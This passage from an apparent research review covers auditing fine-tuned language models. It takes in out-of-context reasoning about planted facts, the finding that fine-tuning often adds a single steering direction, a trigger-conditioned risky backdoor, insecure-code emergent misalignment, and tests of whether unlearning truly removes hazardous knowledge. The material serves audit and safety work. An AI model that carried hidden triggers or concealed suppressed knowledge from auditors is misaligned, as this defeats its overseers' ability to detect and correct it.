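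Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, had found similar results with invented people and their birth years. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Facts to combine | Chance | Trained separately | Trained side by side | Given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years → were they born in the same year? | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 |
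| One birth year and "same year as" → the other's birth year | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Two "same year as" facts → do the outer two match? | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

Written reasoning helped less here. After training on worked examples, the model got better at comparing two people's birth years, but it still did no better than chance at recalling who shared a birth year with whom.

### When combination succeeds

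Balesni and colleagues found three situations in which models could combine facts without writing anything down:

- Both facts were in the prompt.
- Both facts had always appeared in the same training document. This may not be real combination, since a model that sees "Russ" and "Showing" together can learn to predict one from the other. It also didn't work in Hu and Gao's experiment.
- One fact came from fine-tuning and the other from pretraining.

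The last situation is the most relevant to an audit. The researchers taught a Llama 3 8B model made-up facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that required combining a made-up fact with a real one, such as who created Nadia's favorite programming language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the made-up fact more than 99% of the time and knew the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, compared with the 64% or so expected if it could always combine what it knew.

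This result helps explain why GPT-3.5 could name a typical food of City 50337. Fine-tuning supplied the city, and pretraining supplied the cuisine.

Balesni and colleagues say that one of the two facts must come from pretraining for a model to combine them, but they tested only one order, with the fine-tuned fact first. The order may matter. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The models could answer a new two-step question if its last fact had served as the last step of another question during training. They always failed if they had seen that fact only on its own. Real facts about Scala have probably appeared in many such roles during pretraining, while a newly planted fact usually has not. An auditor should therefore try questions that start from the suspected new fact and end in common knowledge.

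Zhang and colleagues largely removed the failure by running the data through the same layers twice, so future models with that design might combine planted facts more easily.

The way developers fine-tune a model also matters. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters new facts about real entities, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new facts at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that built on those facts, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The same models correctly answered just over half of such questions when the questions built on their original facts.

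In 25% to 56% of the errors, the model answered with the new fact itself, for example by giving "Japan" as the name of a head of state. An automatic grader would mark this answer wrong, but an auditor who compared it with the base model's answer would see what fine-tuning had added.

Shi then added a term to the training loss that makes the model represent the new country as it would if the name were in its input, and accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%. Two models can therefore reproduce the same planted fact equally well but differ greatly in how often it affects their other answers.

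Newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could answer about 10% of one set of two-step questions without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them, and a third of the three-step questions, when the prompt included filler text after the question. GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions with four or five steps. These results suggest that a current model would also use a planted fact in more indirect ways than the Llama models did, but they don't show how often, because all the questions draw on knowledge from pretraining.

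### From behaviour back to a name

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, such as guessing from a German reply that Pangolin wrote it. This reverses deduction, which goes from "Pangolin speaks German" to a German reply.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 question-and-answer pairs about each of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these behaviors but contained no examples of them.

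In one experiment, the researchers put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, then asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It also did so 49% of the time with no sample replies, so the German text accounts for only part of the result.

GPT-4o couldn't identify the other two chatbots, Albatross and Axolotl. After seeing vowel-heavy replies, it became less likely to call itself Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. The smaller GPT-4o mini couldn't name any of the three.

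In the other experiment, the sample replies were in the training data too. The researchers further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on the descriptions, using seven rounds of replies in which a rising share of words began with vowels. By the fourth round, half the words in its answers began with vowels. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that share.

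From the third round, the model called itself Axolotl more often than either of the other names. But this tendency had already begun to decline, and by the sixth round it was below its starting level. Further training may have erased the descriptions, or the model may have learned the habit without connecting it to the name. Either way, an auditor who tested only the final model could have missed an inference that earlier versions made more often.

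Even the Pangolin result may not involve much reasoning. Imran and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may simply have linked the name to speaking German, so that German text makes the model more likely to produce the name. They suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, which the model couldn't answer from that link alone.

### Finding the city without the codename

An auditor who knows to ask about City 50337 can easily detect what the model inferred. The original GPT-3.5 usually refuses to identify the city, while the fine-tuned model often answers "Paris". The auditor can confirm the answer by asking about the city's country and food, using made-up codes as a control. The auditor could also ask for the city's distances to many known cities and check whether they fit Paris's location.

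Without the codename, ordinary prompts would probably reveal almost nothing. Both models would give Paris as the capital of France, and neither would be likely to mention City 50337. Comparing their answers might instead show a change in form. Treutlein and colleagues found that models trained to answer only 0 or 1 got worse at other kinds of task, and the chatbot descriptions biased Imran's models towards short replies. If the auditor asked for the distance between two cities, the fine-tuned model might give an unusually terse, rounded figure, which would suggest that the training was about geography but not that it involved a hidden city.

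The best way to find the codename depends on what the auditor has.

Each codename appears in about 5,000 training examples. An auditor could list strings that are common in the data but unfamiliar to the base model, and ask the fine-tuned model what each one means. This is much easier than noticing that the distances can be used to work out a location.

An auditor could try all 100,000 five-digit codenames with a short question. The model might name one of its five cities even for codenames that were not in its training data, so the auditor would have to look for codenames whose answers stand out. This search would be far harder for Functions, where names are six random letters and there are about 309 million possibilities.

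Given only the models before and after fine-tuning, methods that look for tokens made more likely by fine-tuning might work on Locations, because the model trained on replies such as "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa." They would probably not recover a function's name in Functions. Treutlein and colleagues trained only on the assistant's replies, which in Functions contain outputs such as −19, while the name appears only in the user's message. They had access to GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they couldn't compare activations.

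Every training example and test question in Locations came with a system prompt saying that the assistant works for a GPS company and can look up the real name behind each city code. An auditor who used the right codename but left out that prompt might get a success rate lower than the 56% measured with it.

Some inferred facts can affect ordinary answers directly, without a codename. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that other researchers trained to give bird names from the 19th century. The model began to act as if it were living in the 19th century on other subjects too. No training example stated the date, but asking the original and fine-tuned models a few questions about current technology or politics could reveal the change.

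## How an inferred fact is stored inside the model

In July 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reported that fine-tuning a model on tasks such as inferring a city from scattered distances mostly adds one fixed direction to its activations, much as a researcher does when steering.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on the Locations and Functions tasks and on two tasks about risk. In one risk task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in scenarios that never labelled the options. The researchers then tested whether it would correctly describe itself as risky or safe. In the other risk task, it learned to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger.

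### One direction out of 64

To simplify the analysis, the researchers put a rank-64 LoRA adapter on a single layer's MLP. For an input x, the adapter adds the vector

Δ(x) = BAx

Because B has 64 columns, this vector could point in very different directions for different tokens. The researchers compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. If the adapter used its 64 dimensions evenly, the vectors for two unrelated tokens would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value.

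They collected the added vectors at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing a French and Spanish fleet. Across all 780 pairs, the absolute value was almost always close to 1. They left the trigger task out of this measurement. For the other tasks, the adapter was adding roughly

Δ(x) ≈ c(x) · v

where v is a fixed direction and c(x) is a number that can change from token to token.

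This doesn't yet show that the adapter adds a *constant* vector, because cosine similarity ignores length. c(x) could be large at "City 12345" and tiny in a text about naval history. A rank-1 adapter has only one direction to add, so it would score exactly 1 on this test whatever it had learned.

A better test replaces c(x) with a constant. The researchers extracted v from the adapter, either as the first principal component of the added vectors or as their average after scaling each to length one. They then scaled v to the average length of the added vectors and used it to steer the original model. On Functions, the extracted vectors came close to the adapter's accuracy in early layers, but they were less consistent and generalized less well.

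Adapting one layer worked as well as or better than adapting every layer, except on the trigger task, where every setup did poorly. The best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. On Functions and Locations, models with adapters on all layers almost completely failed to infer the hidden fact, probably because they overfitted. The single-direction account therefore applies to a restricted kind of fine-tuning that happened to work. The GPT-3.5 models that first inferred the cities may store them differently.

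### Training only the vector

The researchers also trained steering vectors without an adapter. They froze the model, started from a random vector, and adjusted it until the model predicted the training answers well. On the risk, Locations and Functions tasks, these vectors induced out-of-context reasoning at least as well as the adapters did.

For cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename's tokens. An adapter has to learn when to take effect, but here the researchers supplied the link between the codename and the city, so the vector had to supply only the city. An auditor who doesn't know the codename would find the link harder to discover than the city.

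In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on models trained to write insecure code or to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. The table shows how often the models correctly described their trained behaviour.

| What the researchers trained | Insecure code | Word "ring" | Word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|
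| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single vector matched the large adapter on insecure code but did somewhat worse on the word game. The tables don't include scores for the unmodified models, but a separate test provides a rough floor: steering an insecure-code model's base with vectors from a risk task gave 18% to 22%. The vectors for the two tasks were nearly perpendicular, so they don't seem to share a general direction for describing the model's own behaviour.

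### Why one direction can be enough

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations* proposes that the base model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo or caution, and has circuits that use it for many purposes. In this account, training finds a vector that moves the activations towards this representation, which the existing circuits then use. This would explain how a model trained only on distances can answer questions about a city's food. The researchers call the hypothesis "fuzzy", and they did not trace the circuits.

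The best causal evidence for it comes from much smaller models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on geometric relations between 5,175 cities that appeared only as codes. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

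Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models that had predicted their pretraining data almost equally well. In a separate version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the activations raised accuracy from 17% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 17% when the coordinates were shuffled among the cities, so the improvement came from the correct geometry.

Yang and Park also trained two models that performed poorly to imitate one that performed well. Training them to copy its activations raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to 28% and 27%, while training them to copy its next-token probabilities left it at about 7%. Two base models with similar outputs can therefore differ greatly in what later fine-tuning lets them infer. However, the task is very different from naming Tokyo, and Yang and Park could not identify which property of the activations caused the improvement.

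Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 on versions of Functions and Locations. The ability to name the function or city appeared and disappeared across checkpoints, while scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. They conjecture that the underlying representations break and recover, but the fluctuating scores alone can't confirm this.

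If the hypothesis is right, a single vector should do worse when the base model has no suitable concept. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to make a Qwen model predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The vector explained 39% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for an adapter trained on the same task and 27% for a linear formula. When the researchers shifted every input by 0.5, so that it fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's figure dropped to 11%.

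The vector acted only at the last token of the prompt, so one applied at more tokens might do better. But the contrast with mathematical reasoning fits the hypothesis. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained vectors improved accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning did on most model and dataset pairs, presumably because the base models could already do much of the mathematics.

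### Reading the direction

Methods that average activation differences over unrelated text should be well suited to finding a fixed direction that appears even in a passage about Nelson. However, finding the direction doesn't reveal what it means.

The researchers read the extracted vectors with the logit lens. For the cautious model, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Kannada words for reducing, along with "clarinet". For Tokyo, they included "teger", "URI" and "engender". The vectors for functions were also unreadable. An auditor could therefore recover the vector that makes a codename mean Tokyo and still be unable to tell from the logit lens that it relates to Tokyo.

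Depth may be part of the reason, because the logit lens skips all the later layers, and the vectors for Tokyo and 3x + 2 worked best in earlier layers than the one for risk. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) got around a similar problem in reading vectors that make models refuse requests. They worked out how attention transforms a vector, and this revealed readable concepts even when the vector itself had none. It is not yet known whether this would work for a vector that stands for a city.

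Comparing the vector with known concepts may not help either. The obvious candidate for Tokyo is

v_naive = (average activation at "Tokyo") − (activation at the codename)

Steering with such a vector works well in early layers, but in the published comparison, which covers functions, the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious ones. Training again with a different random seed also produced quite different vectors for the same function. Even for risk, where the logit lens works, an *Interim Research Report* on the Gemma experiments gives a similarity of only about 0.5 between the trained vector and the adapter's, and the trained one seemed harder to interpret.

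Different vectors can have the same effect if later layers respond to only part of each one. Cheng and colleagues could set up to 85–96% of a refusal vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. Some of the same entries also mattered in vectors made by different methods.

It therefore makes more sense to identify a vector by what it does. An auditor could add it to the base model's activations at a made-up name, such as "City 99999", and ask which country the city is in. If the model answers "Japan" with the vector but refuses to answer without it, the auditor has learned about the city without reading the vector. The experiments used the trained vectors in much the same way, but with the codenames from training.

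### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In the trigger task, the model should choose the risky option only when the trigger is present. Adding a constant vector at the last token of every prompt produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new prompts like those in training, even though the task seems to require more than a constant vector.

Attention offers an explanation. At each layer, the last token's activation h produces a query, and each earlier token j has a key k(j). The closer the match, the more information the model copies from token j. Leaving out scaling and normalization, adding v changes the score to

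(W_Q(h + v)) · k(j) = (W_Q h) · k(j) + (W_Q v) · k(j)

The last term depends on which tokens are in the prompt. If W_Q v matches the trigger's key, the model attends more to the trigger whenever it appears, and the information it copies from the trigger may happen to favor risk. This doesn't happen without the trigger, because the prompt then contains no matching key.

To test this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the original model's. When they did so in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

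The result provides little evidence about out-of-context reasoning, because the model did not pass the test for it. The test measured whether the model could report that it had a trigger, and both the vector and the adapter scored below the original model. The experiment shows that a constant vector can store a conditional *behaviour*, but because the adapter failed too, it remains unclear whether such a vector can store knowledge of the condition.

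*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* gives another example of a conditional effect. Its researchers trained steering vectors to make a model give bad medical advice while penalizing changes to its answers on other subjects, and the vectors had little effect outside medicine. But steering vectors may not usually work through attention scores. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores, their refusal vectors lost only about 9% of their performance.

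A conditional effect makes steering less informative for an auditor. Even if the averaged difference contained the right vector, adding it might not change the model's answers to ordinary prompts, because none of them would include the trigger.

### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from LoRA adapters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick up a preference, such as a love of cats, from training on number sequences. A copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, had written the sequences. LoRA training installed a direction close to the one the instruction had produced. Resetting the activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the acquired preference. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference in any of three models.

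Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a larger contrast in Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the model on insecure code, which can cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and measured how far its activations moved along a direction associated with such answers.

| Fine-tuning | Cosine similarity with the direction | Harmful answers on other subjects |
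|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full | −0.10 | 0.3% |

One suggested explanation is that a small adapter reuses an existing direction because it lacks the capacity to build a separate solution for insecure code. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since smaller Qwen models showed no such peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced harmful answers on other subjects about 22% of the time. Still, an auditor who has practised only on test models with small adapters may expect a simpler internal change than a fully fine-tuned model contains.

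### Facts taught by documents

The account remains largely untested for planted beliefs, such as the cake claim. Some evidence is compatible with it. Steering with the average activation difference makes models bring up baking, and Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs with rank-1 adapters. But those adapters add vectors whose size depends on the input, so they can do more than a constant vector.

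The dilution experiments count against a simple version of the account, because the constant shift faded in the Qwen and Gemma models while the belief mostly survived. The shift may encode the general subject of baking, while the temperature may be stored in changes that appear only when the text makes it relevant. The cake claim also combines several details, and the base model probably does not have an existing concept that covers them all.

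Existing representations seem to matter for facts that the training text states outright. Yang and Park taught small Pythia language models which cities invented people lived in and which countries those cities were in, then asked for each person's country. The weakest of ten models answered 22% of the held-out questions correctly. Training it to copy a stronger model's late-layer activations raised this to 40%, while training it to copy its own original activations raised it to only 26%. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, a related experiment with synthetic cities, Park (2026) found that fine-tuning on some tasks hindered models from fitting new cities into their existing map.

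Neither experiment tests whether the new facts lie along one direction. A direct test would train a single-layer adapter on the cake documents mixed with web text, extract its main direction, and add only that direction to the base model. If the model then wrote oven code that heats to 450°F, the one-direction account would extend to at least this planted belief. If it only talked more about cakes, the temperature would have to be stored in the part of the adapter's change that the extraction left out.

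## Checking whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it

Fine-tuning can add planted beliefs and inferred facts to a model, but unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove information, such as private data, copyrighted text or knowledge that could help someone cause harm. The base model has this information, and the auditor has to find out whether the unlearned model still does.

Researchers divide the test data into a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, point out that the major benchmarks score unlearning by the model's outputs. One of them, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. A model that kept every fact about an author but stopped stating any of them could pass it.

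### What the main methods change

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, which makes the text more probable. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Developers usually add a term that protects the retain set, so training minimizes

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_forget and L_retain are the next-token losses on the two sets, and λ sets how much the retain set matters. Nothing limits how far the first term can fall, so too much gradient ascent can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces that term with a penalty for agreeing with the forget set, and usually does less damage.

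Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles activations. As Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, it pushes the activations on forget text towards a random direction at chosen layers, and keeps the activations on retain text close to the base model's. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, the objective is roughly

L(θ) = ‖h_θ(x_f) − r‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_base(x_r)‖²

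where h is the activation at the chosen layer, x_f and x_r are forget and retain text, r is a fixed vector in a random direction, and α balances the two terms.

Developers can also train the model to give a different answer, such as "I don't know" or a plausible substitute. A model meant to forget the Harry Potter novels might learn to name another character wherever the books name Hermione.

Each of these objectives changes what the model writes or computes on the forget set, but none measures whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

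### The relearning test

In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain the unlearned model and see whether the knowledge comes back. The result proves little unless they also retrain a model that never had the knowledge, since that model may learn it just as quickly. Suppose an unlearned model can name an invented author's birthplace after 20 steps of training on the author's biography. If a model that never read about the author also needs 20 steps, the test gives no evidence that the unlearned model had kept anything. But if the other model needs 200 steps, the difference suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

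Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the answers out of the retraining data. Earlier researchers had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked questions that those books answer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided this. They used gradient ascent to remove 200 questions and answers about ten TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. One author's famous books were "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Given the first title and asked for the other, the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law". After they retrained it on questions that mentioned the first title but not the second, it wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again. Nobody could work out that title from the retraining data, so it must still have been stored in the weights.

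A Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. After retraining on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger".

When the unlearning was light, this kind of retraining recovered the missing names or titles more than 70% of the time on both datasets, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, retraining for more than 40 steps lowered the success rate, so an auditor who tries only one length of retraining could miss knowledge that is still there. *BLUR* (2025), a follow-up benchmark, found that recovery was stronger when the retraining data overlapped more with the unlearned data.

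### A control that never had the knowledge

Leaving out the answers works for a book title but not for a broad ability such as reading Korean, because almost any Korean text teaches some of it. To test for a broad ability, researchers need a control model. Lee and colleagues trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control of the same design on English alone.

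They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were nearly the same. This is about as good as unlearning can get, judging by outputs. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. They found the same pattern with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

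A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only control, so the head start came from the bilingual model's old weights. The researchers tried several learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

This experiment shows most directly how comparing outputs can fail. Two models gave nearly the same next-token probabilities on the tested text, yet one had kept something useful for Korean. Other prompts might still have shown a difference between them. The models were also tiny, and the head start in Korean could have come from general features of the language rather than any particular fact.

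### A model that no prompt could revive

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make the open-weight model Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code across 100 successive unlearning requests. They then tried several ways to bring the knowledge back.

| State of the model | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.90% |
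| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| After quantization to 4-bit weights | 0.00% |
| With five forgotten examples in the prompt | 0.01% |
| With paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| With a jailbreak prefix | 0.03% |
| After brief retraining on the forget set | 78.21% |

Earlier studies had found that quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can undo unlearning. Here, neither quantization nor any of the prompts recovered the knowledge, but retraining brought the model to within a point of its score before unlearning.

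However, the unlearning had damaged the whole model. With a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. If a model can no longer predict ordinary text, prompting won't reveal what it still stores. Much of the recovery may have come from restoring its general ability. Retraining on an equal amount of unrelated text, which could not have taught the model those abstracts, brought accuracy on the forget set back to 65.7%.

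The experiment also lacked a control model that had never seen the abstracts. Such a control matters because retraining taught the models something new. In one run, accuracy on the forget set rose to 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can improve what a model later relearns. A simpler explanation is that more training on a text makes a model better at predicting it.

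A milder case gives better evidence of suppression. RMU at a low learning rate cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 48.9%, while accuracy on the retain set fell only from 65.5% to 58.6%. Retraining on the forget set brought accuracy on it back to 79.8%. The model still worked before retraining, so general repair can't explain most of the gain, although a control model never trained on the forget set would have helped confirm this.

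### How far the activations moved

Xu and colleagues also measured how much unlearning had changed the models internally. For each layer, they ran the base model on a set of texts and found the two directions along which its activations varied most, called the first two principal components. They then measured how far the average activation moved along each direction, and averaged over the L layers:

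PCA distance = (1/L) Σ √(Δ₁(i)² + Δ₂(i)²), summing over layers i

Here Δ₁(i) and Δ₂(i) are the movements along the two directions at layer i. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), shows whether texts that had similar activations in the base model still do in the unlearned one. It is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and 0 if none of it remains.

The table shows models after gradient ascent over 100 requests. I give the learning rate because it largely determined how much damage the unlearning did.

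| Model | Learning rate | PCA distance after unlearning | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1% → 80.0% |
| Yi-6B | 0.000006 | 31.7 | 0.0% → 78.2% |
| Yi-6B | 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.0% → 2.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.000005 | 40.4 | 48.4% → 77.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.00006 | 33.9 | 0.0% → 0.2% |

In Yi-6B, the distance measured before any retraining distinguishes the two versions that later recovered from the one that did not. Accuracy could not, because it was at or near zero in all three. But the scale differs between models. Llama collapsed permanently at a distance of 34, while Qwen recovered from a distance of 40. An auditor would therefore need several unlearned versions of the same model to interpret a given distance. The distance also measures only how much a model changed, and a model can change a great deal without losing the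 fact in question.

### A probe for memorized text

In May 2026, Rupa and Andy tried a more specific test. Their probe, unlike a truth probe, separates text that a model has memorized from similar text that it has not. They trained it on several pairs of texts and tested it on a pair left out of training, because a probe tested on its own training pairs could pass just by learning their words.

The experiment started with a transformer of about 810,000 parameters that had memorized a sentence containing an invented secret, such as the number 88492. Four of five published unlearning methods reduced the secret's probability from nearly 1 to about one in 8,000 or less. The fifth, gradient ascent, failed. The probe scored 1.000 on every edited model. However, these perfect scores mean little, because each model held only one secret and there was no other memorized sentence to hold out for testing.

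A version with nine secrets fixed this. The researchers used MEMIT, which edits the weights that hold an association, and the probability of recall fell from 0.978 to 0.00008. The probe still scored 1.000 on held-out secrets. They also trained the model to copy a clean model that had never memorized the secrets. The trained model stopped reciting them, but the probe scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the clean model at any layer. As in the Korean experiment, training a model to copy another's outputs left traces of the old knowledge in its weights.

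The relearning results are less convincing. Retraining on the secret raised its probability above 90% within one to three steps, depending on which weights the researchers had edited. The unedited model took two steps, which is odd because it already recalled the secret almost perfectly. The test also lacked a model never trained on the secret, and a very small model might learn a single sentence from scratch in a few steps. In another test, the researchers included such a model and retrained only on background text without the secret. After 50 steps, the secret's probability was below 0.3% in the edited model and below 1.6% in the never-trained one, so the retraining had not restored the secret.

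The probe also has limits on ordinary language models. On Pythia-70M, which can recite software licences from its pretraining data, the probe scored 0.929 both before and after gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training. But it used only a handful of texts. When the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, scores reached 0.929 about one time in 20, so the original scores are weak evidence.

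A probe trained on the licences failed to detect a string that the researchers had added to the same model by fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 50% at nearly every layer. A probe that works on knowledge from pretraining may therefore miss knowledge from fine-tuning. Even when a probe works, an auditor can only use it to check whether the model has memorized a text they already have, not to discover an unknown secret.

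#### A score below chance

Rupa and Andy's unlearning method trains a model so that memorized and ordinary text look alike along the direction the probe uses to tell them apart. After this training, a new probe got every held-out answer wrong at Pythia's last layer. The information was all still there, because reversing each answer gives 100% accuracy. A probe that finds nothing should score about 50%, so an auditor who took 0% as proof of erasure would be mistaken.

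They therefore recommend reporting the larger of a and 1 − a, where a is the probe's accuracy. This number is never below 0.5, and with few texts it averages well above 0.5 by chance. An auditor should therefore compare it with the same calculation on shuffled labels.

### Which weights matter for the forgotten text

TRIAGE, a set of measures published in September 2026, looks at the weights. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ask how sensitive the model's loss on a text is to each weight. For weight i and a collection of texts C, they compute

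F_i(C) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θ_i)²

This is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably change how well the model predicts the text. They call the full list of these values Concept Fisher, or CoFi. The shift caused by unlearning is

ΔCoFi(C) = 100% × ‖F_base(C) − F_unlearned(C)‖ / ‖F_base(C)‖

A companion measure, CHess, uses second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the loss around the current weights. It seems to have a high noise floor, since it shifted by about 22% in models that unlearning had barely changed.

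Besides the forget set and general text from Wikipedia, the researchers use a helpful third set of related text that the model should keep. The table gives results for four of the 12 unlearning methods they tried on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on the forget set as a share of the original accuracy.

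| Method | ΔCoFi, forget set | ΔCoFi, related text | ΔCoFi, general text | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% |

ATU had almost no effect. RMU affected the forget set slightly more than related text, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, affected related text more than twice as much. Gradient ascent affected general text most of all. RMU and gradient ascent look similar if the auditor checks only accuracy on the forget set.

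Ataee and Triantafillou then ran the same relearning test on 11 of these models. Models with larger shifts on the forget set tended to recover more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65), so a large shift is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Part of this correlation is trivial, because three of the 11 models had forgotten nothing and so had a tiny shift and nothing to recover. Among the models that had forgotten something and still worked, DPO had the largest shift but had lost little accuracy that could return, so the shift was a poor guide to recovery in at least one case. With so few models and no never-trained control, an auditor can't use the correlation to predict whether a particular model will recover.

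A small shift in CoFi is also ambiguous for facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. On TOFU, where researchers teach the model facts about invented authors shortly before removing them, most unlearning methods barely changed CoFi. Removing such recent, shallow additions may require little change, or the methods may have failed. The auditor has to go back to testing the model's answers to find out which.

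### Reading knowledge from scattered activations

Unlike PCA distance and CoFi, a measure published in November 2026 doesn't need the base model. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compare a question about a subject with an anonymized version, for example by changing "Harry Potter" to an invented name. For question i they subtract the activations:

Δv(i) = h(question i) − average of h(anonymized versions of question i)

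The subtraction should cancel what the two questions share, such as grammar, and leave what the model associates with the name. The researchers divide the questions into ten groups, average the differences within each group, and scale each average to length one. The fragmentation score is the average squared distance between these ten vectors:

S = average of ‖d(a) − d(b)‖², over all pairs of groups a and b

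If the model has stored knowledge of the subject, the activation vectors should point in a similar direction and S should be near 0. If it has none, the vectors should scatter and S should approach 2.

In ten models, questions about Harry Potter gave lower scores than questions about TOFU authors, whom the models had never encountered. The average gap was about 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 2. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions may concern authors with little in common, which could scatter the activations regardless of familiarity. Training a model on the TOFU authors and asking the same questions again would show whether knowledge causes the gap.

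Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models. Gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B eliminated measured recall of the text it was meant to forget but left the fragmentation score almost unchanged, as expected if the knowledge was only suppressed.

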